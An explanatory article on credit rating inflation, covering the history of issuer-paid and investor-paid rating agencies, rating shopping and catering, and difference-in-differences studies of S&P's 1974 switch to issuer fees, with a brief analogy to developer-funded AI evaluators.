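# Issuer-Paid and Investor-Paid Credit Ratings as a Test for Rating Inflation

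## Credit ratings and who pays for them

A credit rating is an opinion, written as a short code of letters, on how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Companies called credit rating agencies publish these opinions, and three of them, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, dominate the business. Most agencies charge the borrowers they rate, but a few charge, or once charged, the investors who use the ratings. Critics have long suspected that agencies give overly high ratings to borrowers who pay them. Researchers have been able to test this suspicion because both arrangements have existed, sometimes at rival agencies and sometimes one after the other at the same agency.

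### Bonds, default and the rating scale

A bond is a piece of a loan that investors can buy and sell. A company that needs $100 million might sell 100,000 bonds at $1,000 each, pay $50 a year in interest on each, and return the $1,000 after ten years. The company is called the issuer. Governments and cities issue bonds too. An issuer that misses a payment is in default, and its bondholders may lose some or all of their money. Investors therefore demand a higher yearly return, or yield, on bonds they think are risky. When they grow more worried about a bond, its price falls and its yield rises, and the issuer will probably have to pay more interest the next time it borrows.

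Large banks and insurers often assess credit risk themselves. Smaller institutions and private investors mostly lack the staff to do so, and *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) describes the agencies as one of several kinds of adviser that do this work for them. Sound borrowers also benefit, because a credible outside opinion distinguishes them from weak ones. Both investors and borrowers therefore have some reason to pay for ratings.

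S&P's scale runs from AAA, for an "extremely strong capacity to meet financial commitments", to D, for a borrower in default. Plus and minus signs divide most categories into three steps, called notches.

| Category | Notches, best to worst | Group |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | AAA | Investment grade |
| AA | AA+, AA, AA- | Investment grade |
| A | A+, A, A- | Investment grade |
| BBB | BBB+, BBB, BBB- | Investment grade |
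| BB | BB+, BB, BB- | Speculative |
| B | B+, B, B- | Speculative |
| CCC | CCC+, CCC, CCC- | Speculative |
| CC and C | CC, C | Speculative |
| D | D | In default |

S&P's letter grades express the probability of default. Moody's and Fitch also account for how much lenders would lose in a default. Moody's spells its grades differently (Aaa, Aa and so on). BBB- is the lowest investment grade, and BB+, one notch below it, is the highest speculative grade. Many regulations and fund rules treat bonds above and below that line differently, so this notch can matter far more to an issuer than the others.

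### Ratings sold to readers

In April 1909 John Moody, who had earlier produced manuals of company accounts, published a book that graded nearly 1,300 American railroad bonds on an eleven-step scale from Aaa to E. He sold the book to investors and charged the railroads nothing, and it carried no advertisements. He based the grades mainly on public figures, especially the share of a railroad's earnings left after it paid the interest on the bond and on all debts ranking ahead of it.

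Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, used this episode to test whether ratings give investors information when no regulation requires anyone to follow them. They compared issuers whose bonds Moody had graded lower than market yields implied with issuers that got the same grade without this bad surprise. After publication, yields on the first group's bonds rose by 14 to 26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) relative to the second group's. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices also narrowed for the bonds that Moody rated, which made them cheaper to trade. Because Moody had mostly rated strong railroads, whose bonds were easy to trade anyway, Bernstein and colleagues used the yields on a railroad's other bonds to predict whether he would rate a given one. Some weak bonds had received a grade only because the same railroad also had strong bonds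 outstanding.

So an agency paid by its readers could produce grades that the market took seriously. The episode also shows that issuers had reason to care about their grades before any law mentioned ratings, since a disappointing grade raised the yield investors demanded. We can't tell from it whether Moody would have given higher grades if the railroads had been his customers. By the mid-1920s, three competitors, Poor's, Standard Statistics and Fitch, had begun selling ratings, all to investors. Poor's and Standard Statistics merged in 1941 to form S&P.

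### Regulation and the move to issuer fees

US bank regulators began to rely on ratings in 1931, when they let national banks carry highly rated bonds on their books at cost but required them to carry lower-rated bonds at market value. In 1936 they barred banks from buying speculative bonds, as defined by "recognized rating manuals." State insurance regulators brought ratings into their own rules over the following decades. In White's view, the bank regulators had in effect given the rating agencies' judgments the force of law and guaranteed the agencies customers.

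Investors paid for ratings for almost sixty years after Moody's first volume. S&P began charging municipal issuers in 1968, and Moody's began charging for corporate ratings in October 1970. S&P did the same for corporate bonds in July 1974, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) finds that S&P's ratings then rose to the level of Moody's. It was obvious from the start that an issuer that disliked its grade could threaten to take its next bond elsewhere. White notes that a *New York Times* reporter raised this with an S&P vice president in 1968, and that the executive denied there was any conflict of interest. An agency might also threaten a reluctant issuer with a harsh unsolicited rating.

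One common explanation for the change is that fast photocopiers spread through offices in the late 1960s, so an investor who had bought a rating manual could copy it cheaply for others. Financial History (2015) describes investors who got ratings this way without paying for them, which economists call free-riding. This was always a risk, because a grade is only a few letters long and easy to pass on. News reports of the time suggested that the agencies were struggling to raise enough money from subscribers.

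Another explanation is that regulations made issuers willing to pay for ratings, because banks and insurers could hardly consider a bond without a suitable one. The agencies may also have needed more money for staff. Moody's employed no more than four people between 1920 and 1935, and a 1974 report on municipal ratings linked the later hiring of professional analysts to the new fees. It is unclear whether the agencies introduced the fees to pay for analysts or hired analysts because the fees had brought in more money.

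White says that the reasons for the switch have "never been thoroughly explored", and Smith and Wright (2021), in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, call the historical literature on bond rating after 1950 "sparse". Regulation explains why issuers were willing to pay, but the photocopier better explains why the agencies first asked them in 1968, when the ban on speculative bonds had already stood for more than thirty years. The uncertainty matters to researchers because, if whatever led S&P to change its fees also changed how it graded bonds, comparing its ratings before and after 1974 would not isolate the effect of the new fees.

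The best-known regulation came only after both agencies had switched. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revised its rule on how much capital securities firms must hold against losses, tying the amount partly to the ratings of the bonds they owned. The SEC created the category of nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO) to define whose ratings counted, and soon confirmed that Moody's, S&P and Fitch qualified. Other regulators then adopted the category.

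SEC staff had disagreed about this step. Smith and Wright found in the commission's files that some officials thought market prices were a better guide than ratings. A recent SEC inquiry supported these officials' view. It had found that analysts who rated the Penn Central railroad's short-term debt knew by 1969 that the company might soon go bankrupt, but kept its grade at "prime" until three weeks before it did so in 1970. A draft of the rule had required a rating from one NRSRO, and the final version required ratings from two. The SEC didn't explain the change, but Smith and Wright think it may have been meant to guard against inflated ratings.

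Status as a nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO) means less today than the name suggests. The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings, and SEC staff (2025) stress that registration is not a "seal of approval". Ten agencies were registered as NRSROs at the end of 2024.

### Who gains from a high rating

A higher rating lowers the interest an issuer must offer, and an investment-grade rating lets it sell bonds to buyers who could not otherwise hold them. Apart from any legal requirements, many pension plans and bond funds have their own guidelines that require ratings from particular agencies, often Moody's, S&P and Fitch by name. Some bond indices also include only bonds that specified agencies have rated.

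An investor-paid rating is free of pressure from the issuer, but regulation can give the investors who buy it a reason to want high ratings too. US state insurance regulators, whose joint body is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), translate most NRSRO ratings into their own grade, as NAIC's *Rating Agencies* explains, and that grade helps to determine how much capital an insurer must hold against a bond. An insurer would therefore gain from a generous rating on a risky bond, because it could collect the high yield while setting aside little capital. Investors who already own a bond also have reason to fear a downgrade. Demos, a policy research group, describes how, when the agencies still relied on investors' fees, large institutions used their influence to delay downgrades or to hear of them early.

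### Why investor payment is hard to sustain

A rating agency may prefer to charge issuers even if it has no intention of inflating ratings. *Who should pay for ESG ratings?* (Lovo and Olivier, 2026) models an agency that always reports truthfully and chooses only whom to charge. If it sells ratings to investors, their trades move the market price, and other investors can infer the information from the price without paying, which limits the agency's income. The model mainly concerns ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, but it also describes credit ratings if all investors care about everything the agency measures. In that case, the agency does better by charging the issuer. A switch to issuer fees therefore does not prove that an agency intends to sell favourable ratings.

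Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, models competition between issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies, where the issuer-paid ones can inflate their ratings, meaning they grade higher than their evidence supports. The investor-paid agencies are more accurate in his model, but they don't take over the market because some investors free-ride and because issuers and issuer-paid agencies adjust to the competition. He also finds that investor-paid ratings make society worse off, since two agencies pay to collect the same information.

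Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, see a possible advantage in issuer payment. In their model, investors buy ratings that measure what a firm is worth, while firms buy ratings that also reflect how hard their managers work. When a rating of the second kind affects the terms on which a firm can renew its debt, its managers have more reason to keep its finances sound. None of these three theories measures how generous actual ratings are, but they help to explain why researchers have so few investor-paid agencies to study.

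The few investor-paid agencies are small. Egan-Jones started in 1995 and sold its ratings to subscribers. In 2013 White found that it was the only NRSRO that still charged only investors, though it has since become a leading supplier of private ratings, which only the issuer or selected investors see. Rapid Ratings, also investor-paid, was not an NRSRO in 2013. Two other investor-paid agencies, LACE Financial and Realpoint, were moving towards issuer fees under new owners. At the end of 2023 Egan-Jones accounted for 0.67% of outstanding NRSRO ratings, and the three large agencies for 94.15%. Government bonds raise the large agencies' share, but even among ratings of corporate issuers Egan-Jones had under 7%.

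### The question after 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 made a dispute among specialists public. The agencies had given high ratings to securities backed by pools of American home loans, and many of these securities collapsed in value when borrowers stopped paying. In 2013 the US government sued S&P for fraud over its ratings of such securities from 2004 to 2007. Coffee (2010) argued that piecemeal rules could not remove the conflict of interest, and presented a return to payment by subscribers as one of lawmakers' basic options.

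Bad ratings from issuer-paid agencies do not prove that issuer payment caused them, since an agency paid by subscribers could also have misjudged the housing market. White notes that issuer fees had been normal since the early 1970s, yet he knows of no noticeable case in the 1980s or 1990s in which an agency gave in to an issuer's pressure. He also cites research suggesting that the agencies' standards had, if anything, become stricter. Testing whether issuer payment raises ratings requires comparing ratings that differ in who paid for them and in as little else as possible.

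AI testing now raises a similar question. Outside organisations examine AI models for dangerous abilities and other faults, and some depend on the model's developer for money, computing credits or privileged access. A developer that dislikes a report could withhold this support the next time, much as an issuer can take its next bond to another agency. Governments and customers who rely on the reports would want to know whether evaluators who receive such support write milder reports than those who don't.

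## What rating inflation is and what can be mistaken for it

An agency inflates a rating when it gives a higher grade than its own evidence supports because someone gains from that grade. An agency that gives a weak company an A because its analysts think the company is strong has made a mistake, but it has not inflated the rating. If the analysts conclude that the company is a BBB and the agency publishes an A to keep the customer, the rating is inflated, even if the company later repays its debt in full.

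*The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2013) models an agency that learns how sound an issuer is and can misreport it. The agency weighs a higher fee now against the harm to its reputation if highly rated borrowers later default. The risk to its reputation only partly deters misreporting, because investors who see a default cannot fully distinguish "bad luck" from "bad ratings". Researchers have the same problem, because they can see the published rating and, years later, whether the borrower paid, but they rarely know what the analysts believed.

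### Honest ratings that look inflated

Some agencies use a looser scale for everyone. Caixin's *信用评级行业的结构性重塑* (2026), a column on reforming China's rating industry, reports that AAA ratings covered 65.7% of the country's outstanding credit bonds in early 2026, against less than 1% of American corporate bonds. If Chinese agencies had raised every borrower by the same number of notches, investors could subtract those notches and lose no information. But no grade exists above AAA, and 90.54% of the 6,552 issuers had AA or better, so the grades barely separate strong borrowers from weak ones. Chinese regulators began a campaign against inflated AAA ratings in March 2026, so they evidently suspect more than a loose convention. But one can't tell from the percentages alone how much of the leniency is convention and how much is favour to clients.

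Rating scales can also measure different things, as those of Moody's and S&P do. In *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019) therefore compared S&P mainly with Egan-Jones, which uses the same scale and defines its grades in the same way. They warn that even then, a higher S&P rating does not necessarily indicate inflation, because the two agencies may use different models or judge a company's prospects differently.

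An agency may also give a higher rating because it knows something that others don't. Suppose a company has privately agreed to sell a division and use the money to repay half its debt. An agency that has seen the contract might give an A-, while one that works from the published accounts gives a BBB. Here the higher rating is the more accurate one. A company is more likely to share private information with an agency it has hired, much as an AI developer may give a tester it supports better access to its models. A change of payer can therefore change both the agency's information and its incentives, which makes their effects hard to separate. Comparing ratings with later defaults and frauds can help show whether issuer-paid agencies do know more.

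Slow updating makes ratings too high when a company is in decline. S&P and Egan-Jones both try to look past the ups and downs of the business cycle, so some delay is deliberate. An agency that was merely slow would be late with good news too, and would rate improving companies too low. Badoer and colleagues found that after Egan-Jones began to cover a company, S&P was more likely to move towards Egan-Jones's rating, and moved faster, if S&P's rating had started out more favourable. This suggests that S&P's favourable ratings in particular were out of date. It doesn't explain why, since an agency can be slow to downgrade because it is cautious or because it doesn't want to upset a client.

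Agencies also make mistakes. Moody's found an error in the computer model behind its ratings of eleven constant-proportion debt obligations, a type of complex security. Its tests showed that correcting the error would have lowered their ratings from AAA to the AA range. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) cites this case and another in which a rating committee learned of a model error but left the ratings in place for several months. Such an error is honest as long as nobody at the agency knows about it. Once the committee knew, its ratings no longer reflected its own evidence. Whether they then count as inflated depends on why the committee kept them.

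### A rating as a sum

A small equation helps to keep these explanations apart. Count notches upwards from D, which is 0, so that BBB- is 12 and BBB+ is 14. An agency's rating of a bond, R, is then

R = Q − S + K + P + E

where

- Q is the bond's true credit quality, as far as public information reveals it;
- S is the agency's general strictness, meaning the notches it takes off every bond (a lenient agency has a negative S);
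- K is the adjustment the agency makes for its private information;
- P is the softening due to the payer, which is the inflation that researchers want to measure;
- E is error, including the effect of out-of-date ratings.

This treats every notch as an equal step in risk, which is not quite true, but it is close enough to show the problem. Now take two agencies that rate the same bond and subtract one rating from the other:

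R₁ − R₂ = (S₂ − S₁) + (K₁ − K₂) + (P₁ − P₂) + (E₁ − E₂)

Q drops out because both agencies rated the same bond. Researchers like such comparisons because they don't need to know how good the bond really is. But the other factors remain. Suppose an issuer-paid agency gives a bond BBB+ and an investor-paid agency gives it BBB-. The issuer-paid agency may have added two notches to please its client. It may also be two notches less strict with everyone, have good news that justifies two notches, or be wrong by two notches. Any combination of these that adds up to two notches would also explain the gap.

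A gap of zero doesn't prove that nobody inflated, either. An agency that is otherwise one notch stricter than its rival will match it exactly if it softens each rating by one notch. If two issuer-paid agencies soften their ratings equally, P cancels out of the gap between them along with Q.

Collecting more bonds reduces random errors, which average out over thousands of ratings, but it doesn't remove a difference in strictness between the agencies. If one agency charges every issuer it rates and the other charges none, then general leniency at the first agency will look the same as leniency toward its clients, however many bonds both agencies rate.

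The case of Hannover Re, a German insurer, shows that a gap between agencies' ratings can have several explanations. A former finance chief of the company recalled that a Moody's official told him in 1998 that paying for a rating "could have a positive impact" on the grade. Hannover declined. As Fulghieri and colleagues recount, Moody's rated the company anyway, at first one notch below S&P. It then cut the rating in stages, the last time by three notches in March 2003, while S&P and another agency, both of which Hannover paid, kept their ratings high. The same gap could have arisen because Moody's was punishing a company that refused to pay, because the two paid agencies were protecting a client, or because Moody's sincerely held a darker view.

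Comparing ratings of different companies is riskier still, because Q does not cancel. Several studies have found that unsolicited ratings, which an agency publishes without a request or a fee, are lower on average than ratings issuers pay for. In Fulghieri and colleagues' model, this gap arises without any bias against companies that don't pay. Strong issuers buy ratings because a good grade is worth the fee, so the companies left with unsolicited ratings are weaker.

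### Shopping

Shopping raises published ratings even if P is zero at every agency. An issuer asks several agencies what rating they would give, then hires only the most favourable. The payment terms made this easy, since an agency was typically paid only if the issuer used its rating. Brian Clarkson, while president of Moody's rating business, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired.

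Imagine two honest agencies with the right general strictness and no private information. Each is one notch too high half the time and one notch too low the other half, independently of the other. The issuer sees both ratings and publishes the higher one. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| Agency A's error | Agency B's error | Error in the published rating |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
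| +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

The published rating is too high by an average of (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4, or half a notch. Neither agency has favoured anyone, and each agency's ratings would be right on average if the issuer had to publish them all. With three agencies to choose from, the published rating is too low only if all three agencies' ratings are too low, which happens one time in eight. The average error therefore rises to three quarters of a notch.

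If an investor-paid agency were just as honest and error-prone but published every rating it made, its errors would average zero. A researcher who compared its ratings with the published issuer-paid ones would find a gap of half a notch and might well attribute it to the fee. The fee is in a sense responsible, because issuers can shop for ratings only if they choose and pay the agency, but no analyst has distorted a judgment. The gap is therefore not inflation as defined here, although some economists use the word for any upward bias in published ratings.

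In *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model issuers who can look at several ratings and disclose only the best before auctioning their assets. If an asset is simple, honest agencies give it similar ratings, so the issuer gains little from shopping. As assets become more complex, the ratings spread out, and at some point shopping becomes worthwhile. Similarly, if the errors in the example above grow from one notch to two, the average bias doubles to a full notch. This is one possible explanation for high ratings on complex mortgage securities before 2008 that doesn't require a dishonest agency.

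Investors in that model don't fully allow for the selection. In *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015) examined what happens when they do. The result depends on whether investors can see which agencies the issuer has approached. If they can, they assume the worst about any rating the issuer hides, so the issuer discloses every rating it has bought and the bias disappears. If they can't, a missing rating might be bad or might never have existed, so issuers can go on hiding bad ratings. Investors then mark prices down to allow for this and are right on average, but they are still wrong about particular projects, and some bad ones get funded. The SEC proposed in 2009 that issuers disclose preliminary assessments from rating agencies, but it did not adopt the rule.

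Issuers appear to shop for ratings on ordinary corporate bonds too. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2020) estimates which agencies tend to view a given company more favourably than others do, and finds that those agencies are more likely to rate its new bonds. Issuers also often delay a less favourable rating until after they have sold the bond. Bonds with ratings biased upwards by shopping were more likely to default, though investors accounted for the bias. The pattern was strongest among bonds with only one rating, which makes sense because an issuer that gets two ratings has little room to shop. Bolton and colleagues note that a corporate bond with two ratings would always have them from S&P and Moody's.

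### Catering

Catering is when an agency raises a rating to win or keep business. It inflates P itself, whereas shopping only selects favourable errors. Bolton and colleagues model both practices. In their model, an agency is more likely to overstate quality if many investors take ratings at face value or if it expects to lose little from being caught. They think both conditions are more common in a boom.

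In practice, shopping creates the pressure to cater. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a rating team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he was able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and got the AAA ratings he wanted. An agency that loses a deal this way may apply its standards less strictly next time.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to distinguish shopping from catering using collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if the assets in the pool are mediocre. Much of the agency's job is to decide how large the AAA tranche can safely be.

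If agencies are honest and issuers shop, CDOs with two AAA ratings should perform better than CDOs with one. Suppose that the issuer in the half-notch example publishes both ratings if they agree and only the higher one if they differ. A single published rating is then always one notch too high, while two matching ratings are too high or too low equally often. If agencies cater, investors learn much less from a second AAA rating.

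Investors seem to have suspected ratings shopping when only one of Moody's and S&P had rated a CDO. Among 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, they demanded about 4 to 5 basis points more yield on the AAA tranches of deals with one rating. Griffin and colleagues estimate that saving 4 basis points was worth about $1.5 million on an average deal, three times a typical rating fee, so a second rating more than paid for itself. Yet the odds of an "event of default", a formal breach of the conditions in the CDO's documents, were a little over a third as high for deals with one rating as for deals with both, after allowing for asset type, year and initial yield.

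This counts against pure shopping, but not decisively, because only 11% of the deals had just one of the two ratings and the difference comes mainly from the last years before the crisis. *Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) had found the reverse, that tranches with one rating were more likely to be downgraded. But that study covered securities inside CDO pools, whereas Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves, and its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

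More revealing evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which both agencies' inputs were available. Moody's and S&P often disagreed about the assets. Their estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 57%. Still, when both agencies rated a CDO tranche and one gave it AAA, the other nearly always did too.

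The agencies reached the same grade by departing from their own models. If S&P's model allowed an AAA tranche of 70% of the deal and S&P approved 80%, Griffin and colleagues recorded an adjustment of 10 points. They found that when Moody's model allowed 10 points more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted upwards by about 7 points. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more, Moody's adjusted upwards by about 3.5. An honest agency has no obvious reason to do this, since its rival's model doesn't change the assets in the pool. But the banker could tell one agency what the other would accept.

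S&P might have had good reasons for its adjustments that its model left out. This reading is supported by the fact that the adjustments also followed Moody's model when S&P's own model was the more generous, so S&P was not at risk of losing business. Griffin and colleagues suggest that bankers may have sized the tranches to fit Moody's model, which would produce the same pattern. They also tested whether deals with large adjustments did worse than others, which should not have happened if the adjustments reflected real strengths. An adjustment one standard deviation larger raised the odds of a later downgrade by S&P by 93%. Moody's adjustments also predicted its own downgrades, though less strongly. Downgrades are the agencies' own decisions, so they measure a change of mind more directly than they measure losses. Still, it is hard to see why an agency would abandon adjustments it had believed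 in.

Griffin and colleagues say they cannot entirely rule out other explanations, but their evidence for catering is strong because they compare each agency's published ratings with the results of its own model. That comparison comes close to the definition of inflation. It does not show what would have changed if investors had paid for the ratings. Moody's and S&P were both issuer-paid, and a researcher who looked only at the gap between their ratings would have found almost nothing.

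### Finding a comparison that isolates the payer

Few researchers can examine an agency's models directly. The rest need an identification strategy, which is a comparison that separates the effect of payment from other effects. The general method is to identify something that could be mistaken for inflation, then find a comparison in which it stays the same while the payment, or the pressure that comes with it, changes.

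| Lookalike | A comparison that helps to exclude it |
|---|---|
| Looser scale | The same agency under two payers, or with clients that matter more and less to it |
| Private information | Later defaults among borrowers with the same grade, which should be rarer if the agency knew more |
| Slow updating | Improving companies alongside declining ones |
| Honest error | Many ratings, to see whether mistakes favour the clients with most to gain |
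| Shopping | Ratings that the issuer cannot hide, or changes made after it has chosen the agency |

Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, apply this method to loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. In 2005 Disney arranged to borrow up to $2.25 billion on these terms. A cut from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, because the contract set the same rate for both grades. A further cut to A- would have raised the rate by one basis point, or up to $225,000 a year. Both are one-notch cuts by the same agency to the same company's rating. If the agency hesitates more over the cut that costs its client money, its general strictness can't explain the difference.

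That is roughly what Herpfer and Maturana found. Agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost it more. Shopping can't easily explain this, because the borrower had already chosen its agencies and signed the loan. To test whether companies with more to lose were hiding bad news from the agencies, Herpfer and Maturana looked at a collapse in commodity prices, which the affected companies could hardly hide, and found the same pattern. They concede that any one of their tests could have another explanation, but think it improbable that a single alternative would explain them all.

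Every comparison of this kind assumes that something stayed the same. The comparison based on loan contracts holds the agency and the company fixed, but all its agencies were issuer-paid, so it shows the effect of a stronger conflict of interest under one business model. To measure the effect of changing who pays, researchers need an agency that switched, as S&P did in 1974. In that comparison, S&P's general strictness cancels out as long as it didn't change.

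## S&P's switch from investor to issuer fees in 1974

S&P charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until July 1974 and charged issuers after that. Comparing its ratings before and after the switch is the simplest test for inflation, but it can mislead because the bonds sold in 1975 were different from those sold in 1972. Oil prices had jumped and the economy had been through a recession, so many borrowers were weaker and an honest agency would have rated them lower. S&P's average rating could therefore have fallen even if it had become more generous.

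Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by using Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark. They studied corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout those years, so only S&P changed who paid. This difference-in-differences design compares the change in S&P's ratings, the affected group, with the change in Moody's ratings, the control group, over the same period.

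### How the comparison works

To subtract one agency's rating from the other's, a researcher must put both on the same scale. Moody's Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba and B correspond to S&P's AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB and B. Moody's did not divide its categories into notches until April 1982 (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard 2014, *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*), so its earlier ratings can be compared only by full category. If the categories are numbered from 1 for B to 6 for AAA, a bond that Moody's rates Baa and S&P rates BB has a gap of 2 − 3, or −1.

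The two scales don't have to match perfectly. If S&P's BBB had always been slightly stricter than Moody's Baa, that difference would be present both before and after July 1974 and would drop out of the result. Ederington, Yawitz and Roberts (1984) also found, in *The Informational Content of Bond Ratings*, that investors treated the two agencies' ratings as equally reliable measures of risk, which is somewhat reassuring.

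The table below uses invented averages to show the calculation.

| Average rating | Before July 1974 | After July 1974 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 3.8 | 3.7 | −0.1 |
| Moody's | 4.0 | 3.7 | −0.3 |
| S&P minus Moody's | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

Moody's average fell by 0.3 because borrowers had become weaker, while S&P's fell by only 0.1, from 3.8 to 3.7. If S&P had responded to the weaker borrowers as Moody's did, its average would have dropped to 3.5, so the estimated effect of the switch is a rise of 0.2 of a category. Someone who looked only at S&P would conclude instead that it had become slightly stricter.

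The equation for a rating, R = Q − S + K + P + E, helps to show what this number contains. Comparing ratings of the same bond removes Q, its true quality, and taking the change in the average gap also removes any lasting difference in S, the agencies' general strictness. If the errors average out and nothing but S&P's payer changed, what remains is

change in gap = change in S&P's P + change in S&P's K

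The design can measure how much the switch raised S&P's ratings, but not how much of the rise came from favours to clients (P) and how much from private information about them (K).

### The rise in S&P's ratings

Jiang and colleagues found that while S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, or a little over half a notch on the modern scale.

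An average of this size could come from a small change to every bond or a large change to a few. For example, S&P could have raised one bond in five by a full letter and left the rest unchanged. Companies whose bonds were raised would have noticed, especially if the bonds moved from BB to BBB and became investment grade.

Jiang and colleagues put the benefit to issuers at roughly 10 basis points of yield, or $51,000 a year in 1974, which is over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. These figures imply a bond of about $51 million. The saving doesn't show whether the higher grade was deserved, because investors would accept a lower yield if S&P had discovered that the company was safer than they thought, or if S&P had overrated the company and they believed it.

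The sample begins after Moody's switched to issuer fees in 1970, so it can't be used to test whether Moody's ratings rose relative to S&P's at that point. If issuer fees raise ratings by the same amount at both agencies, and the two are otherwise equally strict, Moody's ratings should have risen above S&P's in 1970, and the gap should have closed when S&P switched in 1974.

| Period | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | Expected gap |
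|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 1970 | Investors | Investors | None |
| October 1970 to June 1974 | Issuers | Investors | S&P lower |
| From July 1974 | Issuers | Issuers | None |

The bonds from 1971 to 1978 fit the last two rows. If S&P had also rated corporate bonds lower than Moody's in the 1960s, when investors paid both agencies, the fees could not have created the gap, though S&P's switch to issuer fees might still have closed it.

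Municipal bond ratings suggest that S&P was not stricter than Moody's in every market. Smith and Wright describe a 1974 report in which John Petersen, a specialist in municipal finance, observed that S&P gave municipal issuers somewhat higher ratings than Moody's did. S&P had charged these issuers since 1968. It was stricter than Moody's on corporate bonds while investors paid for those ratings. The comparison is only suggestive, because analysts judge a city's finances differently from a company's.

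### Which bonds got higher ratings

S&P might have loosened its standards in 1974 for reasons unrelated to fees. For example, a new head of ratings could have decided that the agency had been too pessimistic. Moody's ratings would not have changed, and the difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly include the whole rise in S&P's ratings as an effect of the switch to issuer fees.

Jiang and colleagues divided the bonds by how strong the conflict of interest was likely to be. They looked at the fee S&P could expect, since an agency has more reason to please a client that pays more, and at credit quality, since weaker issuers have more to gain from a better rating. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

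In effect, this adds a third subtraction, between bonds with a strong conflict and the rest. Suppose half the bonds had a strong conflict and S&P raised their ratings by 0.4 of a category relative to Moody's, while the other half didn't change. The average rise would be 0.2, but the difference between the halves would be 0.4. A general loosening at S&P would have raised both halves equally and so would cancel out. Any explanation other than the fees would have to involve something else that changed at S&P around 1974 and mainly affected the bonds with a strong conflict.

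The result for expected fees is more telling than the result for weak companies. Weak companies differ from strong ones in many ways that might affect their ratings. They suffer more in recessions, their prospects are harder to judge, and they are closer to the investment-grade cutoff that regulators care about. Expected fees are more directly connected with S&P's new source of income. But fees generally rise with the amount borrowed, so bonds with high expected fees are often large, and S&P may have treated large bonds differently for other reasons.

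### Better information as an explanation

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, accepts that issuer-paid ratings were more optimistic but argues that they were also better informed. He expects issuers to share more nonpublic information with an agency once they have a contract with it, because the contract creates a continuing business relationship.

Bonsall used both agencies' switches in a difference-in-differences design. When Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, S&P still charged investors and could serve as the control. When S&P switched in 1974, Moody's could serve as the control. This is a useful addition to a study of S&P alone because an unrelated event is unlikely to have coincided with both switches.

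He looked at how the companies and their bonds fared after the agencies had rated them. When an issuer-paid agency was more optimistic, the company tended to be more profitable later, which is hard to explain if the agency was merely flattering its clients. A better rating reduces a company's interest bill, but a saving of $51,000 a year would hardly show up in the profits of a company able to borrow $51 million. More plausibly, agencies favoured growing companies, which were going to do well anyway and would need to sell more bonds and pay more fees.

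Bonsall also found that differences between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings were associated with narrower gaps between dealers' buying and selling prices. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that the other trader knows more than they do, so a narrower gap suggests that the ratings had given the market useful information. But *Credit Ratings* (2024), a paper on how companies finance themselves, notes that agencies began to distribute ratings to the public for free only when issuers started paying. This wider access might narrow the gap even if analysts knew no more than before.

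His most important finding is that after an agency adopted issuer fees, its default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of the agency that still charged investors. If S&P had started giving high ratings to weak companies and had changed nothing else, one would expect its predictions to get worse.

However, the improvement may not have come from private information, because the new fees also helped to pay for more analysts. Smith and Wright cite the economic historian Richard Sylla, who found that the agencies had only a "handful" of analysts before the change, while by 1995 S&P had 800 and Moody's 560. Most of that growth came long after 1974, but even a few more analysts could have improved the work of such a small staff. If access to the issuer made the ratings better, an investor-paid agency would struggle to match them, but if the extra money did, funding from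 another source might work as well.

### The recession and parallel trends

Difference-in-differences depends on parallel trends, the assumption that the affected group and the control would have changed by the same amount without the event. Here, this means that the gap between S&P's ratings and Moody's would have stayed the same if S&P had kept charging investors. Researchers can't observe this directly, but the three and a half years from 1971 to the switch give them some data to check whether the gap was steady beforehand. If the gap was already closing in 1972, something other than the new fees was probably affecting it.

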